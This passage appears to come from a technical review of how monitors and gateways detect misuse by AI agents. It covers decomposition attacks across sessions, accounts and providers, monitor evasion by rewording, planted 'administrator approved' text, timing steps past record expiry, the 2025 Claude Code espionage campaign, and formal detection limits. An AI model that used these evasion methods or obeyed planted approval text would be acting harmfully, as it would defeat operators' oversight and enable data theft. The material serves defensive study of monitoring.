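Longer reasoning often improved detection little or not at all. When Pramod and colleagues prompted Gemma to reason step by step before giving a score, it wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, but its AUC on decomposition rose by only 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much and did slightly worse. Small models are an option for decomposition that takes less compute, since even the two-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.90 with the whole history. On injection, the AUC of the monitor that judged actions fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest one.

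Blocking also slows the agent, which has to wait for each verdict. In one scenario that Hagag and colleagues ran, the memoryless monitor was so slow that the agents completed only about 40% of their turns before time ran out.

### Long transcripts

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript may still overlook things. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and short-session results did not predict which monitors would fail. An operator therefore has to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will be used on. The Oxford benchmark's harmful decompositions average 30 to 42 messages, so its good results may not hold for an agent that works all day.

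Wang and colleagues' ShadowMem defence keeps a shorter record. As the agent works, a language model updates a separate memory with facts that matter for security and discards the rest. The same model then uses this memory when judging the agent's behaviour. If the memory stays below a fixed size, the computation grows only in proportion to the session's length.

The model has to decide which facts to keep before it knows how the attack will end. In the patent example, when the agent creates the ZIP file, the model would have to note that the file holds a copy of the document, even though compressing a file looks routine at that point. If the model discards that fact, the final deletion will look harmless. Fixed code that stores results, as in Sapien, does not have this problem, but it needs a policy that specifies which results to store.

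### Planted text in the monitor's own input

A monitor that reads the whole transcript also reads any text an attacker has planted there. The mildest effect, shown by the near-chance results of the content-framed monitors, is that the planted text triggers a flag even though the agent ignored it. An attacker could use this to interrupt honest sessions. More dangerously, planted text could lead the monitor to give a low score.

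Pramod and colleagues ran a small test of the second danger. A language model rewrote the planted instruction and the agent's explanations to look innocent, but had to keep the harmful calls. It had five attempts per trace and was told after each failure why the monitor had flagged the trace. It got past the content-framed monitor in 5 of 40 injection traces and past the monitor that judged actions in 2 of 40. With a more sensitive threshold that used the full 10% allowance for false alarms, none of the 40 got past the monitor that judged actions.

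These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a test against a weak attacker, who could change the words around an action but not the action itself. The test also did not separately measure the effect of instructions aimed at the monitor, such as a note in a ticket saying that an administrator has approved the transfer.

To protect the monitor, one model could read the untrusted text and another could decide, as CaMeL does for agents. Pramod and colleagues tried this, but the deciding model gave the top suspicion score to about a quarter of the harmless decomposition traces, apparently because the reading model's summary had biased it. The quotes monitor also uses two steps and did not have this problem, but its quotes are word for word, so they may include the attacker's text. An operator could instead hide all tool results from the monitor. In the planted ticket example, this would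 protect the monitor from the attacker's instructions, but the monitor could no longer detect that the email address came from the ticket.

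## Attacks spread over several sessions, accounts or agents

A monitor can evaluate only the transcript it receives, and an attacker can often choose where one transcript ends and the next begins. Every stateful inspector needs a key to assign each call to a record, and it evaluates the call using only that record.

A SIP firewall can group messages by phone call because every message in a call carries the same call identifier. An agent's developer chooses what counts as a session, usually a single conversation, and the user can start a new one at any time. An attack can then continue in the new conversation, or through another account, another agent or another company's model.

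### One rule, three sessions

Suppose a company's gateway looks for three steps: reading a password, copying it into another document, and sending that document outside the company. It blocks the call that would complete all three. The attack in the table, adapted from a case in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), takes three days and uses two employees' agents. The last three columns show how many steps the gateway has on record if it keeps one record per conversation, one per account, or one for the whole company.

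| Call | Account | Per conversation | Per account | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: read a settings file and save its password in the agent's notes | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday: turn the notes into a "weekly digest" in a shared folder | Ann | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday: email the digest to an outside address | Ben | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With a separate record for each conversation, the rule never fires, although it would have stopped the same three calls in a single session. A record for each account contains at most two of the steps. Only the company-wide record contains all three, which lets the rule block the email.

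A new conversation usually starts without the text of earlier ones, so the password has to be stored somewhere between them, here in the agent's notes and a shared folder. Azarafrooz points out that a database row or a queue of scheduled jobs would also work, and that such stores often keep a value without recording where it came from. If they recorded the source, labels could stay attached to the password across conversations, as SafeFlow's labels stay attached to data passed from one agent to another.

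Azarafrooz describes a "mosaic attack", in which the attacker asks hundreds of harmless questions over several sessions and combines the answers into, for example, a map of a company's internal network. No file connects these sessions, so the gateway would have to link them by the questions themselves.

### Reading a user's sessions together

Azarafrooz tested whether a language model can detect such attacks when it reads many sessions at once. The benchmark has 26 attacks, which span about 24 sessions on average, and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the sessions one at a time, as a complete log, or as up to 50 entries that a ranking program had picked as the most unusual.

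In the original attacks, at least one session always looked suspicious on its own. Azarafrooz therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 reword the suspicious sessions until they passed the check on individual sessions, while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. The rewording worked for 90 of 113 sessions.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on the 14 harder harmless scenarios |
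|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| The 50 most unusual entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

When the model read the complete log, it caught only 5 of the 12 attacks that had become invisible in single sessions, and it missed 6 attacks that it caught when reading one session at a time. The log contained everything the model needed, and even the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz argues that a long run of apparently authorised work made the few odd sessions look like noise. Selecting the unusual entries removed much of that harmless material.

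Joining sessions can also expose the monitor to a new attack. An attacker can split an instruction across several sessions, so that the pieces form a prompt injection only when the monitor reads them together.

With so few attacks, the margins of error overlap, and Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, calls the numbers directional. The rewording also targeted only the one-at-a-time check. An attacker who knew how the ranking program worked could try to make the important messages look ordinary to it.

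In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested keeping records for each user. They generated biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. In the attack, a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent these to a strong model and combined the answers. On 50 biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, while the best version of the split attack reached 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses.

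A classifier that judged each part separately had an AUC of 0.60, little better than chance. Training it on these attacks raised its AUC to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then had a model read part of each user's history. A window of fewer than 100 of the latest queries failed once the attacker added enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out. They replaced the window with a buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries from a history of up to 400. With the buffer, Llama-3-70B's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but the smaller trained classifier's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Adding many harmless queries still raised the false-positive rate of every classifier they tested.

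### Several agents on one supercomputer

When the parts of an attack run in different agents, the inspector has to compare the agents' records. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built such a system for supercomputers, where many users' agents share storage. The system, AEGIS (unrelated to the per-call firewall of that name), records each agent's file and network activity and checks it against limits for the agent's job. It also raises an alarm if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time.

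This last rule addresses an attack in which one hijacked agent leaves secret data in a shared folder and another sends it out. In a comparison, the full system caught all four scripted attacks, and a detector that analysed each agent separately caught none. Without the cross-agent rule, the system still caught every attack except the one with two cooperating agents. It detected the other three using limits on data volume, a check for sensitive files and a list of known injection phrases.

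The test is very small. Li and colleagues ran each attack three times on real hardware, but repeating the same script adds little evidence about other attacks. The system raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows, including one in which two agents were allowed to share files. The true share of harmless workflows with a false alarm could still be as high as 46%, by the calculation used for Praetor's 14 trials.

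The system also reacts only after an agent has acted. With one check per second, the median delay was half a second. By then the cooperating agents had sent out about 500 bytes, more than enough for a password.

### Models that belong to different providers

An attacker can do part of the work where the inspector can't see it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed this with models that are now old. The task was to write programs that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused to write them, and Llama 2 70B, an open model that anyone can run privately, rarely could.

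Jones and colleagues asked Claude to write a secure program, without mentioning the flaw they wanted, and then had Llama, an open model, add the flaw. GPT-4 judged that this worked in 43% of 300 cases, whereas neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%. The gain was smaller when the open model was more capable. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude's help.

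Claude's provider would have received only a request for secure code. If the attacker ran the open model privately, the provider could have no record of the harmful edit, however long it stored the account's history.

### Accounts that nobody can link

When an attacker spreads requests over several accounts at the same provider, the provider's logs contain all the requests, but no shared identifier links them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how well any defender could do in this situation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole and split them into 365 requests that models answer. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code.

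For the theory, they assumed an ideal defender that sees every request and knows exactly which piece it asks for. It still cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one for the same piece, because the difference lies in who later combines the answers. Suppose each of the 365 attack requests has one harmless twin. To stop every task, the defender must block one piece of each, and the 91 twins of those pieces with them, which is 25% of the harmless requests. If it accepts fewer such errors, some attacks get through. With one attempt per piece, the lowest achievable success rate is

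1 − B/D

where B is the number of harmless requests the defender is willing to block and D the number it would have to block to stop every task.

In a test with the real requests, a defender who knew exactly what the pieces were kept a separate record for each account, and every attack that used new accounts succeeded. A single record for all accounts stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. If such requests made up 1% of harmless use, the service would block about 0.2% of harmless requests overall, and the blocks would fall on people who regularly need that kind of code.

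The defender does better if honest users keep returning under familiar accounts while attackers arrive under new ones. It could then stop every attack by blocking new accounts' requests for selected pieces, while also blocking about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. This works only if the attacker gives up after one refusal. In the same setting, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues constructed both the tasks and the patterns of accounts, so the results show what is possible but do not estimate how often such attacks occur.

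### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack that used many sessions. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers built a program around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

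The attackers' program kept track of the campaign, decided when to move to the next phase and combined results from different sessions. Claude also saved the services it discovered and the passwords it collected to files, so the work could resume after an interruption. The attackers had a complete record of the operation, while a single session might contain only one routine-looking job. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in.

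At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and says its sustained activity triggered the detection. Over the next ten days, investigators traced its extent and banned accounts as they identified them. By the time the operation ended, the attackers had broken into a handful of their targets.

The case supports monitoring across requests, since the campaign's persistence exposed it when its individual jobs did not. It is weaker evidence for linking accounts, because Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts the attackers used, how they divided the work among them, or which record revealed the pattern. A slower campaign might also not have produced the signal that exposed this one.

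### Account bans and replacement accounts

Anthropic's public statements from 2026 show that the account is still a basic unit of enforcement. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. For one analysis, Anthropic summarized the activity on each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

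Banning an account does not necessarily stop its owner. In February 2026, Anthropic described services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Some customers used these services to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic said (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. SecurityBrief Asia reports that this network mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic, and that Anthropic has built detectors for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

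Distillation requires many similar requests, which such detectors can look for, but a decomposition attack may need very few. The median in the Oxford benchmark is seven requests. An attacker could send each from a different account, leaving little coordinated activity to detect.

Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A record kept under that key would mix the criminals' requests with the legitimate customer's. The report also says that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including individuals working alone.

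### What a wider record costs

Wider records take more storage and computation. Azarafrooz's 54 scenarios total about 2.8 million log tokens, so a model with a million-token window could read only about 15 of them together. A company's agents may produce far more than that. The alternative is to select what to keep, as Brown and colleagues did, but as with ShadowMem, a discarded step may turn out to matter.

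Linking accounts requires information about the people behind them. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make new accounts harder for attackers to obtain by verifying identities or payment details, much as banks do. Honest users would lose some anonymity, and those without the right documents might lose access. The provider would also hold a longer history of what each person asked. Mistaken links can also cause false alarms. If three colleagues share an account and each takes one innocent step, their combined record may look like an attack.

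Chance matches become more common even when every link is correct. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks a fraction p of harmless queries as suspicious, and the service flags any user with three marks. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags an honest user after n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

With p at 1%, this is about 0.01% after 10 queries and 76% after 400. A threshold that suits a single conversation can therefore be useless for a year of someone's work. Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of queries would prevent many of these false alarms but would also let an attacker hide by sending more harmless queries.

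Deleting old entries limits all these costs, but it gives a patient attacker a way through, as the timers in SIP firewalls do. If a rule needs k steps and the record keeps each one for a time T, the attacker only has to leave more than

T/(k − 1)

between consecutive steps. For three steps and a 30-day record, a gap of 16 days is enough, because the first step has expired when the third arrives. In the supercomputing system, the second agent could likewise wait until the time limit for matching the write and the read had passed.

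A label stored with the data, as in SPA, avoids this problem. In the example of Ann and Ben, a label on the digest would still mark it as containing a password a year later. But if the attacker copies the information by hand and types it into a new account, the gateway has no labelled file to check.

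## Why session state does not reveal intent

Even if a provider could link every account to its owner and keep every record forever, it would have a complete history of what each user's agents did but no direct record of why. A longer history does not distinguish an honest user from a dishonest one when both would do the same things for different reasons.

### Two sessions with one trace

A company hires a security tester to find out whether outsiders could reach its payroll data. An intruder wants to steal the same data. Each tells an agent to test the payroll server and list any records it can reach. The two agents make the same calls and get the same results.

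| Call | Result | Tester's reason | Intruder's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the server | A login page | Find weak points to repair | Find a way in |
| Try common passwords | One works | Show that the password is weak | Get access |
| Read the salary table | 200 records | Prove that the data is exposed | Obtain the data |
| Write a report | A file of findings | Give it to the company | Keep it |

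If an authorized security test and an intrusion produce the same trace, an inspector that computes its verdict from the trace must reach the same verdict on both. This is true of learned automata, task policies, labels and transcript monitors, however capable the underlying model. Adding randomness doesn't help, because both sessions still have the same chance of being blocked. The inspector can ask for a reason, which adds text to the trace, but an intruder can give the same answer as a tester. Attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms.

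Real tests and intrusions will seldom match in every detail, but they may match in the details that an inspector records. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for thefts in which an agent recalls stored information and emails it to an attacker. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its own team performs the same operations. Only the recipient differs, and the detector's features did not include it. In tests with 13 models, the detector flagged up to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on the conditions.

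### The detection bound

The overlap between harmless and harmful traces limits how well any inspector can tell the two kinds of session apart. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from harmless sessions and P₁ the distribution from harmful ones. The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the share of harmful sessions whose traces fall in the set and the share of harmless sessions whose traces do. It is 0 if both kinds of session produce the same traces equally often, and 1 if they have no traces in common.

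An inspector flags some group of traces, A. Its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-positive rate, counted over sessions, is P₀(A), so

detection rate − false-positive rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV is the total variation distance. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state this limit for any detector that sees only a given body of evidence. It follows directly from the definition of the distance, so a better model cannot get around it. If the distance is 0.6 and the operator accepts false positives in 1% of harmless sessions, the inspector can detect at most 61% of the harmful ones.

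Even 61% may be out of reach. Suppose an inspector can distinguish only two types of trace, ordinary and odd. The distance is 0.6 in both of these cases:

| Harmless sessions with an odd trace | Harmful sessions with an odd trace | Best detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 61% |
| 5% | 65% | 13% |

In the second case, flagging every odd trace would produce 5% false positives. To stay within 1%, the inspector can flag only a fifth of the odd traces, chosen at random, so it catches 13% instead of 65%. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a classical result from statistics to give the exact limit on detection at each false-positive rate. No combination of monitors using the same information can beat that limit.

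Attackers can also reduce the distance by making their sessions look more like ordinary work, which lowers the limit. A distance estimated from a benchmark's attacks may therefore be too high for an attacker who has studied the inspector.

Many monitors do not reach the limit in practice, so a monitor's failure does not prove that the traces match. *The Oversight Gap* tested whether nine language models could tell when a service holding several customers' personal details had given a customer somebody else's data. When the leaked value was as plausible as the correct one, the distance was 0 and the models scored at chance, as any monitor would. When the value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, the distance was 1 and a 20-line program made no mistakes, but the models averaged only 60.9%. In a further test, telling the models what to check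 raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

Giving the inspector more evidence can raise the limit. Cao and colleagues studied programs that agents had written to play a video game, with built-in checks meant to raise an alarm when a change in the game made the program fail. The checks missed 52% of the failures. They missed about 4% when the researchers added related measurements from the same runs, but still missed 50% when the added measurements were unrelated. These failures were accidental, whereas attackers may try to hide what they are doing, so the gain against them could be smaller.

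### Rules that a watching monitor can enforce

Besides the bound on how often an inspector is right, an older result limits which rules it could enforce even if it never misjudged a step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms, including firewalls, that watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one. They can enforce a rule only if the rule can be checked on each run separately and every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing in the run can repair it. Such rules are called safety properties.

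Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. An automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", can enforce it. The "record opened" flag that would have closed the gap in Praetor's window works the same way.

This result excludes several rules that people want. A monitor cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid will receive the service, because even if it blocks the seller from doing anything else, the seller may do nothing. It also cannot enforce a rule that nobody is shut out of a resource forever, because at any point in a run, someone still waiting might be let in later. A maximum waiting time turns this rule into a safety property, but if the limit is in seconds, the monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the program does not stop the clock. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor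 can prevent from those it can only observe.

A single run also cannot show whether a program broke a rule about information flow, because whether it reveals a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Wednesday when the user's Tuesday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own because the user is free on both days, but comparing the two runs shows that the offer depends on the secret. The paper proves that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never flags an acceptable run will detect no violations of this type.

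To detect these leaks, a monitor has to compare runs. In *The Oversight Gap*, models that only imagined a second run with different secret data were 50.4% accurate, about the same as chance. Models that received the results of a real second run and a rule for comparing the two were 90.0% accurate. Comparing only the field the customer had asked about missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response, while comparing everything flagged 75.7% of clean responses because their details also varied between runs. An agent's second run would also need a sandbox to avoid repeating real actions, such as sending emails.

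A rule against hostile intrusions fails Schneider's conditions if the run contains nothing about permission or purpose, because the same run is acceptable when an authorized tester produces it. An operator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on guessing passwords. Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs, and a ban on guessing passwords would stop the tester.

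*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied more powerful monitors, which can withhold a program's actions, report them to the program as done, and release them later. Such a monitor can enforce a rule that an unfinished transaction must have no effect, even though each transaction breaks the rule until it is complete.

Holding actions back helps little with tool calls that affect the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray proves that a gateway that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it cannot take the money back if the confirmation never comes. Holding actions back also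 adds no information about motive, because the tester's actions and the intruder's would still match.

### When harmful sessions are rare

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely the flagged session is to be harmful. This depends on the detection rate D, the false-positive rate F and the base rate b, the share of all sessions that are harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

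Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the inspector detects 95% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million sessions, 100 are harmful and the inspector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged sessions are harmful, or about 1 in 106.

People often overlook this effect because 95% and 1% both sound good. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

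Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions affect about 20 of those records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be right. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and other plants suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At the time, no one had done such experiments with security staff.

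For half of the flags in the agent example to be right, the inspector would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a harmless one. With 95% detection, that means a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. If their monitor that sees the whole history kept its 94.3% detection and 10% false-positive rates at the agent example's base rate, about one flag in 1,060 would be right.

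The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. If one session in 100 were harmful, 49% of the flags in the first example would be correct. The same monitor might therefore produce useful alarms on a service that attackers often target, but almost none on a general assistant.

A person reviewing the flagged sessions can correct some of the monitor's mistakes but, like the monitor, can't tell the tester from the intruder without information from outside the trace.

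### The user's request as a stand-in for intent

The request that started the session is one source of such information. In the planted ticket example, the agent's task was to answer a customer, and nobody it worked for had asked it to send customer details to a stranger. A gateway can compare each call with the task without information about the attacker's motives.

Ray measured how much it helps a judge to know who gave an instruction, using 123 pairs of byte-identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than 50%, because the two calls were identical. When judges also saw the source of the instruction, a seven-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 96.7% of the pairs, counting ties as half. A three-billion-parameter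 model reached 56.1% and a smaller one stayed at 50%, so the weaker models made little or no use of the source. Ray built the pairs to differ only in the source, so the scores do not predict accuracy on natural sessions.

The request is less useful when the user is the attacker. The tester and the intruder gave their agents the same instructions, so a policy written from those instructions permits the same calls for both. Tiffany and colleagues also assume in Sapien's design that the request comes from the user, which is false if a criminal has stolen the user's access key. An honest user who names the wrong file gets no protection either, because the user asked to delete that file. Sapien's policies still allowed some attacks when the request was honest and correct, and most of those attacks changed only the meaning of a text.

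### Identity, authorisation and purpose

Only the tester has the company's permission. If the gateway holds a work order that names the tester's account, the servers and the dates of the test, it can allow the tester's session and block the intruder's. It can tell them apart because the work order adds a fact to its record that the calls did not contain.

The gateway can check what the server's owner has authorised without establishing what a person intends to do. It will allow every call from a dishonest tester who has a valid work order and keeps a copy of the salaries. It will also block a well-meaning researcher who looks for weaknesses without permission. Most companies would accept blocking the researcher, but the tester's case shows that authorisation offers little protection against a trusted insider.

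Proof of permission has to reach the gateway through a channel the attacker cannot write to. Ray added a short sentence to judge models' input saying that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate for violations by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of 11 models. A gateway should therefore check permission against its own records, much as a phone can stop a forged BYE by authenticating the sender instead of trusting the names in the message.

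Telling other pairs of sessions apart requires other facts. Pandey and colleagues organised the information a monitor might have into a series of steps, including the user's task, the source of each piece of data, what the user has consented to disclose, and whether delegated authority is still valid. They also defined eight classes of violation. The best-informed monitor that examines one run at a time covers seven of them, though covering one of those seven produces some false alarms. It misses the class in the calendar example, where a disclosure depends on information outside the authorised purpose.

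In another test, an agent broke a rule about consent in 22 of 60 runs, through actions that were each permitted. A guard that checked only whether the actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that checked how the actions combined prevented all the violations. The guard had to track what the user had consented to, and the user's intent was not in question.

### Limits and confirmations

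A gateway can also reduce the damage without deciding who is honest. One of Ray's example rules caps the total that an agent may transfer to any recipient in a day. If the cap is c and the agent has already sent that recipient an amount s today, the gateway allows a further payment v only when

s + v ≤ c

The rule is a safety property that needs only one counter per recipient per day, so a gateway can enforce it exactly. With a cap of $500, neither a hijacked agent nor a dishonest employee can send more than $500 a day to one account. They could still send $5,000 by splitting it across ten accounts, so the operator would also need a limit on the total. Honest users who need to pay more have to get the cap raised.

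The gateway can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In the patent example, it could move the ZIP files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, so the user could get the document back whether the loss was an accident or an attack. However, the files would still take up the disk space the user wanted to free. Ray proves that substitution does not let a gateway enforce any additional rules, but it can make a rule less disruptive.

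When an action has no reversible version, the gateway can ask for confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues note that the need for confirmation depends on whether the action can be undone and how much risk the user accepts, which a request alone does not show. They leave the decision to a separate policy that an operator can add after Sapien, but they did not test such a policy.

To guard against prompt injection, the gateway should ask the user, who may also notice a mistake in the original request. A dishonest user would confirm, so in that case the gateway has to ask somebody else. In the payroll example, it could ask the company's security manager before the first password attempt. The intruder cannot answer for the manager as long as the gateway takes the contact details from its own records and not from the session.

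Confirmation by a manager is also subject to the base-rate problem. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the manager will see 9,999 honest ones for each attack and may stop reading them carefully. The operator can reduce the number of confirmation requests by asking only about actions that are both irreversible and serious.

Limits and confirmations work less well for information than for money or files. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can take back stolen data. A decomposition attack may also gather the information from many ordinary answers, so there may be no single call that seems to need confirmation.
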